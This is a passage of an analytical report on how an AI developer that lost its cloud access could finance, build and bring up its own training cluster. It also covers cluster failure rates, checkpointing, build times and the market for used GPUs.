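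Anthropic's history suggests that such a company could still borrow. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, and investors have since lent almost that much for its chips and buildings. Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to limit frontier computing soon.

That seems right for a company that is growing quickly and has a supplier willing to guarantee its debts. But one success is weak evidence about companies that lenders turned away, and Anthropic's revenue was rising at a rate few borrowers can match. A developer that had just lost its cloud access would have falling revenue to show lenders. If Google was the provider that cut it off, it might also have lost its best guarantor. For a small developer in that position, money would probably be a tighter limit than chips or power. With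 a guarantor, it would face much the same wait for chips and power as Anthropic.

### What lenders and guarantors can do

A lease from a special-purpose vehicle offers some protection against a cutoff. Reuters reports that neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom leases unless the other defaults, whereas SpaceX can end its cloud contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. The vehicle's owners can't take back the chips just because they dislike a new model or find a better customer.

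A lessor can take back its chips if the developer defaults, and a cloud cutoff could cause a default. Suppose a developer earns most of its revenue from models it runs on rented cloud machines, and trains new models on leased chips. If the cloud provider closed its account, the developer might miss its lease payments and lose the chips too, even though the provider had no control over them.

A developer can default on a loan even if it makes every payment. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, promises about how the borrower will behave until it has repaid the debt, and breaking one can count as a default. The developer may have to insure the equipment, keep a minimum amount of cash, ask the lender before moving the machines or borrowing more, and obey the law. If a government accused the developer of violating export rules, for example, lenders might have grounds to demand early repayment.

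Lenders can also affect computing capacity that a developer doesn't have yet. Investors in AI XPV Platform release their money in about 16 stages over just over a year, as the racks arrive. If Anthropic defaulted partway through, the investors could presumably withhold the remaining money. The installed racks might keep running while the two sides negotiated, but the cluster would stop growing.

Guarantors gain "step-in rights", which let them take the place of a company that has defaulted. If Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease, Broadcom could take over the lease and decide who used the racks. If Fluidstack missed rent at Lake Mariner, one of the five Fluidstack sites, Google could pay it and take over Fluidstack's lease, even if Anthropic had paid Fluidstack on time. Anthropic would then depend on Google for the building, although it had chosen these sites partly to rely less on its competitors.

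Repossession is a weaker threat for TPUs than for Nvidia GPUs. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else because fewer customers can use them. Lenders would therefore lose more by repossessing them, and have more reason to give Anthropic time to recover. A developer that borrows against GPUs should get better terms, but its lenders could more easily replace it with another customer.

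Anthropic could avoid all of these rights by paying cash for one cluster of 100,000 GB300s. But at $38 billion per gigawatt, the $131.8 billion it had in September would buy only about 3.5 gigawatts and leave nothing for salaries or the computing it already rents.

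## Bringing up and running a new cluster

A developer that has secured its chips, power, building and money still has to install, test and tune the cluster until it can sustain large training runs, a process engineers call bring-up. The 100,000 GB300s in the earlier examples would arrive in about 1,390 racks. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*, each rack holds 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays and 8 power shelves, so the crew would have nearly 50,000 units to check.

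Few companies publicly describe how they bring up a cluster. The most detailed account is *From bare metal to a 70B model*, by Imbue, an AI company that set up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers in 2024. That cluster was small and its chips are now old, but the account shows which parts of bring-up take the most time.

### From racks to a training run

The crew first checks that every part is present, power and cooling work, and the cables match the plan. It then installs an operating system on each server over a separate management network. About 10% of Imbue's servers failed to boot. Some had unplugged or miswired network cables, and others had broken power supplies, bad drives or missing internal wires. Imbue used the healthy servers while the data center's staff and Dell, the manufacturer, dealt with the rest.

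The next step is burn-in, running the machines at full load for days so that weak parts fail before a training run depends on them. RDP's *Burn-In and Validation for GPU Clusters*, a guide from an Indian server maker, recommends three to seven days. The repairs are often physical. To reseat a GPU, Imbue's crew had to slide a 200-pound server out of its rack, remove the cables on top, take the GPUs out and put them back. About a quarter of the servers had loose internal cables, probably because people had knocked them while working on the GPUs.

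Imbue had the most trouble with the network. At first the management software couldn't find any of the 320 switches, because a mistake in the wiring plan had produced eight unconnected networks. After the crew rewired the network, almost every port overheated. Many of the 10,000 links then began "flapping", or alternating between working and broken, but only when they carried traffic. Once about a tenth of the network had such faults, the software could no longer route data around them. Imbue eventually wrote a program to push as much data as possible through every port at once, then disabled or repaired the ports that failed. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* now recommends a standard tool for measuring speed and delay across the network.

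A link can pass these tests and still fail in a collective operation, in which many GPUs exchange and combine their results. Training uses these operations at every step, so one GPU that doesn't respond can leave all the others waiting. Imbue's test for such stalls took 12 to 24 hours, and the company normally ran it only on new or suspect servers.

Storage has to supply training data and store checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Some of Imbue's drives appeared healthy but froze the whole server when a program used them. The crew then installs a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Nvidia's checklist puts this step after the firmware updates and includes running a test job, counting the GPUs the scheduler detects, and switching to the backup controller.

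The first training runs use part of the cluster. Imbue started with 100 to 200 servers, kept those that ran well and built up a "golden" set it could trust. Small runs also expose software problems, especially on new chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the Solar Open project lost 22% of its training speed when it went from 16 servers with Nvidia's B200s to 60, and had to change how it divided the model among them. Some of the project's software tools didn't yet support the B200 properly.

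| Step | Rough time for the first few thousand GPUs |
|---|---|
| Rack and cable checks | 2 to 5 days |
| Operating system and firmware | 2 to 7 days |
| Burn-in | 3 to 7 days |
| Network tests and repairs | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Collective-communication tests | 12 to 24 hours per test |
| Storage | 2 to 5 days |
| Scheduler | 1 to 3 days |
| First small runs | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Stable full-scale run | Several more weeks |

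The times for burn-in and collective tests come from RDP and Imbue, and the others are estimates. All the times add up to about four to nine weeks before the first full-scale run, which fits the month that Nvidia says hyperscalers needed for their first Rubin systems. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* claims that the company brought up GB300 systems "in a matter of weeks". A crew can test later racks while earlier ones are running, so 100,000 GPUs don't take 25 times as long as 4,000. A newcomer should still expect the upper end of the range or more.

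### Why large clusters stop so often

In ordinary training, every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next, so a single failure can stop the whole job. If each chip fails on average once every m hours, a job on N chips stops about every m/N hours.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. That is an average of about 50,700 hours, or almost six years, between interruptions per GPU. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes and have about a 14% chance of running for an hour without stopping.

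Here m covers everything that stopped the job, including problems other than broken chips. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and most of the rest to software and the network. Software failures don't necessarily increase in proportion to the number of chips, so the 30-minute estimate may be too pessimistic. But a larger cluster needs more layers of network equipment. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, link failures alone would stop a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour.

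Meta has since published data from larger jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, that rate implies an interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The paper reports that jobs of that size fail more often, every 18 minutes. The larger cluster spans several buildings, which may account for part of the difference.

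| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Same rate on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| Meta, 2026 | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

The first row, which *TrainMover* (2024) cites, shows how much the rate varies between clusters. A new cluster is likely to be worse than an established one. Imbue's rule of thumb for the newest hardware is that 3% of machines break every week, whereas IBM found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of language models trained on a brand-new cluster, also attributes a higher risk of faulty GPUs to the cluster's newness. But Imbue found that a few bad machines broke repeatedly, so removing them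 improved reliability considerably.

Some faults don't stop the job. In silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong answer without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, caused by corrupted data and other numerical errors, to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the visible damage was 32 wrong values out of the model's 2 trillion.

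### Saving progress and restarting

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a job has to repeat after an interruption, but each one may pause training. Suppose a save takes s minutes, the job stops every M minutes on average, and the developer saves every t minutes. Saving then costs a share s/t of the time. An interruption wastes half an interval on average, which costs another t/(2M). The total is lowest when

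t = √(2sM)

Engineers call this Young's formula. If a save takes 10 seconds, a job with Llama 3's interruption rate should save about every 8 minutes and would lose 4% of its time. A 100,000-GPU job that stopped every 30 minutes should save about every 3 minutes and would lose 10%. The formula works best when interruptions are much further apart than saves, and it ignores the time needed to restart.

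On very large clusters, restarting takes longer than saving a checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 GPUs, even after a lot of work to shorten them. Reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster trained for only 8 of those minutes, or 44% of the time, without accounting for the work it had to repeat.

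Their solution is to divide the job into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated, so the method carries some risk. But on an $8.4 billion cluster, the improvement is worth about $3 billion of equipment.

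Experience seems to matter a great deal. Meta spent 56% of its training time dealing with failures on OPT-175B, an earlier and much smaller run, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* cites. On Llama 3, it kept effective training time above 90% and needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. ByteDance kept 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). A newcomer could probably copy much of this for a cluster of 10,000 to 30,000 GPUs, where published methods work well, but even Meta had to invent a new method for 100,000.

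### Technical trouble at Colossus 1

SpaceX owned one of the world's largest clusters and still had difficulty using it. In *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, Ludlow (2026) reported for Bloomberg on 12 June that the company had planned to train its Grok models on three campuses linked into one cluster. According to people familiar with the matter, the connections between Colossus 1 and the other two campuses, more than 10 miles away, were too slow, and Colossus 1's aging network made the problem worse. SpaceX decided the site was worth more as a rental and leased it to Anthropic. The company didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

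The sites also had different chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site has a mix of H100s, H200s and B200s, while the newer campuses mostly use Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the faster ones finish early and wait for the slowest. A developer can give the older chips less to do, but it has to rebalance the work whenever the mix changes.

Distance alone doesn't explain the trouble. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through fiber, which is long compared with delays inside a building but short compared with a training step of several seconds. Meta trains across nearby buildings by keeping the most frequent exchanges inside each one. To train across its campuses, SpaceX would have needed enough bandwidth between them and software that sent little data over the slow links. It apparently didn't think this was worth the effort.

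The specific faults in Ludlow's report concern linking Colossus 1 to the other sites, and Anthropic can use Colossus 1 without those links. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, therefore goes too far in concluding that SpaceX "could not make the facility work for its own AI models". SpaceX may also have needed less computing. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, an article from the Croatian technology press, reports that monthly downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April.

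Bug also relays a figure reported by The Information that suggests a wider problem: SpaceX used only about 11% of its chips' theoretical speed at Colossus, compared with about 40% at competing developers. Llama 3's 38% to 43% supports the 40% figure, but the 11% figure is second-hand and may not apply to every site or period. If it were right for Colossus 1, the site's 276,000 H100e would have done as much useful work as about 76,000 at a competitor.

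SpaceX's construction speed also made its clusters less reliable. According to *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, 杨's summary of a September report by The Information, the first two data centers opened with much less backup equipment than other large operators install. A single fault could stop a whole cluster, and researchers lost hours of work and some training progress in early power cuts. Employees had bought equipment with little central control, so it varied within a site. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus* adds that some sites ran for months without backup power and cooling. The new managers want more testing before a site opens, even if this slows construction.

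Nobody could have cut SpaceX off from Colossus 1, but the site still wasn't useful for the job SpaceX had planned. A developer that replaced a lost cloud cluster with whatever chips and sites it could get quickly would face the same risk.

### The people it takes

Companies rarely publish how many people run a cluster, but the failure rates allow a rough estimate for 100,000 GB300s, which sit in 25,000 compute trays. At Imbue's rate of 3% a week, a new cluster would need 750 repairs a week. If each technician completes ten a week, that takes 75 technicians. At IBM's rate of 2% to 5% a month, the cluster would later need only 12 to 29. Power and cooling need people on site around the clock. Covering one post all week takes about five employees, so four posts take 20. The other numbers in the table are guesses about the size of a competent team.

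| Work | During bring-up | Once stable | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts and cables | 75 | 12 to 29 | Server makers, contractors |
| Power and cooling | 20 | 20 | Contractors, landlord |
| Network engineering | 15 | 10 | Nvidia, neoclouds |
| System software, storage and scheduler | 20 | 15 | Neoclouds |
| Training speed and fault-finding | 15 | 15 | Little |
| Total | 145 | 72 to 89 | |

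The total of 145 people leaves out builders and security guards, and could easily be off by a factor of two. At $300,000 a person, they would cost about $44 million a year, or 2% of the cluster's yearly cost, so pay wouldn't be the constraint even if the total doubled. The difficulty is finding people who have done the work before, when every large developer and cloud company wants them.

Outside companies can supply most of the labor for bringing up a cluster. Imbue relied on Dell to retest servers and fix firmware, on Nvidia for help with the setup, and on engineers from Voltage Park, a cloud company, to prepare the cluster. IBM found that many failed parts needed vendor repair, so an owner will probably want a support contract anyway. Neoclouds have the most recent experience. According to Converge Digest, CoreWeave was the first cloud provider to bring up Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and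 complete the diagnostic tests. A neocloud could run the whole cluster for its owner, but it would have administrator access to the machines and could withdraw its staff. A developer that wants protection against a cutoff would do better to hire such a company for the bring-up and train its own people to take over.

The developer has to provide the engineers who make training fast and find faults that only appear at full scale, because those engineers need to know its models and code. Any frontier developer that rents already employs them. Such a developer is more likely to lack people who know buildings, power and hardware, and SpaceX's experience shows how hard they are to keep. After Musk replaced the head of the data center team in June, several other leaders left. SpaceX asked its rocket and satellite engineers to volunteer for six to eight weeks, and 杨 reports that more than 1,300 did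 and over 300 joined. Few other companies could spare that many engineers. At least two of those who left went to OpenAI and one went to Anthropic, so both companies are gaining some of the experience they would need to run their own clusters.

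## How long a developer cut off today would need to build its own cluster

A developer that has lost its cloud access doesn't have to prepare its own cluster one step at a time. Once it has the money, it can order chips, arrange power and get a building ready in parallel. But it can't bring up the cluster until it has all three, so the total time is roughly

T = F + max(C, P, B) + U

Here F is the time needed to raise the money; C, P and B are the waits for chips, power and a building; and U is the bring-up time. The "max" means only the longest of the three waits counts.

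Suppose the chips take 12 months, power takes 24 and the building takes 10, and all three start at once. If Nvidia delivered the chips in 6 months instead, the cluster would still start on the same day, and the chips would sit unused for 18 months rather than 12. Faster power would help, but only until the chips became the longest wait. If power took 6 months instead of 24, the developer would save 12 months rather than 18, because the chips would still take 12.

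Some finished buildings already stand idle for this reason. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter, reports that nearly 100 megawatts of completed data center capacity in Santa Clara, California, has no power while it waits for grid upgrades. In Ohio, where Meta put up its tents, the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data center connections. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* attributes this partly to companies being able to build data centers faster than utilities can build power lines.

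The formula is slightly too simple. Large sites open in stages, so engineers can test the first racks while builders finish the next hall. The waits also affect each other, since a buyer whose building is late can lose its place in Nvidia's queue.

### Three cases

In the first two cases, a developer with about as much cash as Anthropic wants a 220-megawatt cluster of 100,000 GB300s, which would cost about $8.4 billion. In one case, it already has chips on order and finds an empty factory. In the other, it has no chips on order and builds on open land. In the third case, a firm with about $1 billion wants 10 to 20 megawatts of IT power. The table gives low and high estimates in months.

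| | Empty factory, chips on order | New site, no order | $1 billion firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–6 |
| Chips | 3–6 | 8–18 | 6–12 |
| Power | 3–12 | 12–48 | 1–24 |
| Building | 4–8 | 5–12 | 1–12 |
| Bring-up | 2–4 | 2–4 | 1–3 |
| Low total | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| High total | 17 | 53 | 33 |

The low total for the factory depends on getting power within four months, as xAI did at Colossus 1 by running turbines without permits. A developer that waited for an air permit might need a year, unless the factory already had a big enough grid connection.

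On the new site, the wait for power accounts for nearly all of the difference between 14 and 53 months. The total is 14 months if the developer gets small turbines or gas engines, and a permit to run them, within a year, and 53 months if it waits four years for the grid, the short end of the usual wait in Virginia. A rich developer would presumably pursue several sites and several kinds of generator at once, so a total of two to two and a half years seems more likely than four.

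The smaller firm would spend $380 million to $760 million at the usual cost per gigawatt, enough for roughly 4,500 to 9,000 GB300s. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that GPU purchases of $30 million to $1 billion take about half a year. If the firm can lease a building that already has power, getting the chips will take the longest, and the cluster could be running in seven months. The firm might finish well before the rich developer on the new site. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for small sites, and a firm that can't find one may wait two years for an electrical transformer.

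A firm that has to build its own cluster can save some time by buying its electrical and cooling systems from one supplier. Giga Energy's *How Giga Builds AI Ready Data Centers* advertises equipment that the company makes itself and tests together at the factory before shipping. This could shorten construction, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for power.

### How long real projects have taken

Epoch AI tracks large data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures build time from the first visible land clearing or construction. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power isn't in place by then.

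The table shows four sites, with dates and capacities from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and from its page on Colossus 1. New Carlisle is the main site of Project Rainier. Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank.

| Site | Start | First large block of IT power | Later total |
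|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, old factory | April 2024 | 139 MW after 4 months | 340 MW after 15 months |
| Colossus 2, old warehouse | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| Abilene, open land | May 2024 | 206 MW after 19 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| New Carlisle, open land | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |

Colossus 2's build time falls within the estimate of 6 to 17 months for a cluster in an old building, with chips already on order. Colossus 1 took less than 6 months, largely because xAI installed and tested racks while work on the site continued.

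Abilene and New Carlisle took 16 to 19 months to become at least about as large as the 220-megawatt cluster, near the low end of the estimate for a new site. But both had a head start that a developer acting after a cutoff would lack. Abilene has had a 200-megawatt substation since 2022, two years before land clearing began, and Amazon designs its own chips for New Carlisle. The 16 to 19 months also exclude the months the companies spent choosing land, negotiating for power and raising money. A developer starting with nothing could therefore reasonably expect to need two years or more.

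Larger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that five newer Stargate sites, begun between mid-2025 and early 2026, will all reach full capacity in late 2028, about three years after they began. Each site needs 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts, including cooling, and its first buildings should open sooner.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by contrast, found that large campuses go up as fast as smaller ones or faster. The company, which sells satellite-based forecasts, examined 138 projects due in 2025. It also found that the median build was five months shorter than its older data implied. SynMax measures build time from land clearing, though, so it leaves out any extra time that a large site spends waiting for power before then. Large campuses also made up 94% of the sample. If that share refers to the number of projects, only about eight were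 smaller.

Even careful forecasts of sites already under construction have been too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when several sites would reach 1 gigawatt of total power, which is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Applying that ratio to its later data suggests that New Carlisle reached 1 gigawatt about two months later than predicted, and Colossus 2 and Abilene about four months later.

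### Why the fastest projects mislead

A developer that plans around Colossus 1 is relying on a biased sample, because the fastest builds become famous, while projects stalled in a grid queue attract little attention and those that never start have no build time to report. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects slated to come online in 2026, but by April it expected only about 200 to do so. An average build time for those 200 would leave out the other 400 or so, and a developer can't know in advance which group it will be in.

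The effect can also appear within one company. Meta's tents were the fastest project in SynMax's data, with land clearing in late April 2025 and the first structures eight weeks later. Yet Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry as a whole.

Companies also have some freedom to choose when they start counting construction time. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction at New Carlisle from September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land being cleared in February of that year and estimates that the same buildings began operating 16 months after the clearing. SpaceX claims that the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days, but Epoch AI's data put it at almost eight months. SpaceX probably started counting well after work on the site began.

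A cluster's completion date can be just as unclear. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Projects that do start often run late. The research firm Currence expects 30% to 50% of the large data center capacity due in 2026 to be delayed, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be*. Currence found no visible construction for about 11 of the 16 gigawatts due that year, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Sims, in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, gives almost identical figures from another firm, Sightline Climate, but these add little evidence because the two firms probably used the same data.

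SynMax reached a similar result from its own images. It expected about 40% of 2026 projects to be more than three months late, and Hardwareluxx's *Fachkräftemangel und Lieferprobleme* adds that the share could exceed 60% for 2027. *Des images satellites et prises par des drones révèlent d'importants retards*, which relays the Financial Times, quotes OpenAI and Oracle as disputing this and insisting that their Texas sites are on schedule. They may be referring to when the buildings will be finished rather than when the computers will be running. At one of those sites, in Shackelford County, the developer aims to hand over the first building in late 2026, and Oracle would still have to install the computers after that.

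### What to prepare before a cutoff

A developer that fears a cutoff should first shorten the longest wait, which for a large training cluster is usually the wait for power. The next table uses the earlier waits of 12 months for chips, 24 for power and 10 for a building, plus three months of bring-up. It applies to a developer that has the cash. "Chips on order" means the chips arrive within four months of the cutoff.

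| Ready before the cutoff | Longest remaining wait | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Power, 24 months | 27 months |
| Chips on order | Power, 24 months | 27 months |
| Site with power | Chips, 12 months | 15 months |
| Site with power, chips on order | Building, 10 months | 13 months |
| Building with power | Chips, 12 months | 15 months |
| Building with power, chips on order | Chips, 4 months | 7 months |

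Securing power saves a year, while ordering only chips saves nothing unless the developer can put them in someone else's building. Keeping a powered building in reserve is also much cheaper than keeping chips, because an empty building for this cluster would depreciate by about $130 million a year and idle equipment by about $1.2 billion. So the best way to protect training against a cutoff is probably to have a powered building and a place in the queue for chips.

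Anthropic has begun preparations of this kind, though with partners that own much of the infrastructure. Anthropic (2025) expected its custom-built Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York to come online throughout 2026. It has also hired experienced data center builders, including Brett Rogers, who spent six years in that work at Google, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure*. Without early hiring, a new team would have to choose sites and negotiate for power while still recruiting.

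Serving an existing model has different priorities from training a new one, because the developer can spread copies over many small sites. If it gets 10,000 of the 100,000 GPUs it needs, it can serve about a tenth of its former traffic. With the same 10,000 GPUs, a three-month training run would take two and a half years, and competitors would have moved on to newer models by then.

Castanet's *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects as industry's construction push* describes Microsoft's plan to link data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin into one "massive supercomputer" with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Linking a dozen small sites would be much harder.

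Chips are likely to be the longest wait for serving, because a small site with power is easier to find than a large one. Ordering chips early could save the serving business several months, though it would not by itself speed up the training cluster. The developer also needs its own copy of the model weights, and software that runs on whatever chips are available.

Renting from another company would be faster than building a cluster. When Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026, it expected access to more than 300 megawatts within the month, according to Epoch AI. A developer that found a similar deal after a cutoff could resume training and serving within weeks, and build its own cluster while it depended on the new provider.

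## Older and second-hand chips as a route for smaller actors

A firm that can't wait a year for new chips can buy used accelerators. Older chips come in small lots and draw less power per server, so they suit the small sites that such a firm can get quickly. A few thousand could train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but they are far too slow to train one that competes with large developers' current models.

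### The resale market

According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, most used accelerators come from hyperscalers that replace old chips with newer ones. Companies that have shut down AI projects sell theirs too, as do some Bitcoin miners. Specialist dealers erase the data, test the hardware and resell it, mainly to neoclouds, smaller companies and research institutions.

Dealers usually sell "used" chips as is, but they test "refurbished" ones and sometimes offer a warranty. Philpot finds that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* describes two A100 servers on sale in China that had been tested but had no warranty, at roughly $20,000 per chip.

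US prices vary by source. In early 2026, Philpot found A100s from about $7,800, for a refurbished card with 40 gigabytes of memory, to $18,900 for one with 80. IntuitionLabs puts the smaller card at $10,000 to $12,000 new, so the refurbished one is only a fifth to a third cheaper, even though the design is six years old. Philpot also reports that used servers with eight H100s cost $150,000 to $180,000, or about $19,000 to $22,500 per chip. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) gives $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100, which overlaps with the price of a new one. Barkr sells valuations to lenders that accept GPUs as security, so it has some interest in making them look like safe collateral.

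The price per chip can mislead because older chips do much less work, so the next table also gives the price per H100e. The new chip in the table is either a GB300, priced at its share of the server costs given earlier, or a similar B300, priced at one-eighth of Philpot's figure of $500,000 for a server.

| | Used A100 | Used H100 | New GB300 or B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $10,000–15,000 | $19,000–30,000 | $46,000–62,500 |
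| Rated speed in H100e | 0.32 | 1 | 2.53 |
| Price per H100e | $32,000–48,000 | $19,000–30,000 | $18,000–25,000 |
| IT power per H100e | 2.9 kW | 1.45 kW | 0.9 kW |

Per unit of computing, used H100s are no bargain, and used A100s cost more than new chips and need over three times the power. Buyers of used A100s are mostly paying to get them sooner. A100s are also easier to house, because a server with eight of them draws about 6.5 kilowatts, which many older data centers can supply to a rack without new wiring or cooling.

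It is harder to find out how many used chips are sold. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, but this is the company's own account, and the requests may not have led to sales. The potential supply is large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 16,000 H100s would be about 0.1% of the total.

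Sometimes a change in the law brings newer chips onto the market. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that, after the November 2026 export rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s they had intended for data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies. A US developer with a powered building could have bought them without joining Nvidia's queue. Some advanced chips also reach buyers in violation of export rules.

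### How long chips stay useful

The supply of older chips depends on how long their first owners keep them. If H100s were profitable to run for only three years, owners would already be selling the ones they bought in 2023. If they stay profitable for six years, most of those chips won't reach the market until 2029.

Companies have to choose how many years to spread a chip's cost over in their accounts. A $30,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses over three years, but $5,000 a year over six. Most hyperscalers assume five or six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three is more realistic, and National Law Review reports his estimate that the longer schedules could inflate earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips last that long. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers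 from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

An analyst named Brightman argues that chips become obsolete after about three years (Fortune, 2026). He considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. This is a good test of whether buying the chip was worthwhile, but it doesn't predict when the owner will sell. The owner has already spent the purchase price, so it should keep the chip as long as running it earns more than selling it or replacing it with something better.

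Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that the resale market is too small to support chip lives of five or six years, and that old chips waste scarce power. The second point is strong, because GB300s do about two-thirds more work than H100s with the same power. An owner short of power therefore has good reason to replace its H100s if it can get GB300s.

The article also claims that rents had fallen to little more than running costs by December 2025, when an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour. That seems exaggerated. An H100 uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour, excluding cooling, at the price Epoch AI assumes, and staff and space are unlikely to account for most of the rest.

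Rents then rose. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers were renewing contracts at rates agreed two or three years before. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which rents for every chip model were higher than a steady six-year decline would predict. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives different percentages, so the exact rises are uncertain, but both reports say that even A100s cost more to rent than in January.

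The research firm Alpine Macro had expected older chips to hold up well, according to Fortune (2025). It pointed out that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was, and that serving a finished model often doesn't require the latest hardware. Microsoft's cloud business kept V100s, the generation before the A100, for about seven and a half years, which also supports the view that chips can have a long life.

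The evidence currently favors a useful life of at least five or six years for AI chips, though much of it comes from a period when new chips were scarce. A long useful life is bad for small buyers. SemiAnalysis found that large AI developers were renewing their H100 contracts and that most providers had no H100s about to become available. If the shortage ended, or if Burry is right that chips lose their usefulness sooner, small buyers would get more chips at lower prices.

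### How long a training run takes

A developer can estimate the length of a training run from four numbers:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilization)

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, for which an A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and an H100 at about 990 trillion, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, meaning the job achieves 40% of the rated speed, 5,000 A100s perform 5,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4, or 6.2 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take 32 million seconds, or about 370 days.

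| | 5,000 A100s | 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 370 days | About 37 days |
| IT power | 4.6 MW | 23 MW |
| Electricity for the whole run | 41 GWh | 20 GWh |
| Cost of the chips, used | $50–75 million | $300–480 million |

The power figures use Epoch AI's estimates for each chip at full load and leave out cooling. The A100s would use twice as much electricity in total as the H100s, but that electricity would cost only about $3.4 million, so a buyer with little money and plenty of time would still choose them. They would fit easily in one of the small sites that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for. The H100s might need more power than such a site has once cooling is included.

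A year-long run also needs spare parts. Philpot estimates from Meta's Llama 3 data that about 9% of H100s fail in a year of heavy use. If used A100s failed at the same rate, the owner would lose about 450 of its 5,000 chips during the run and might have no warranty on them.

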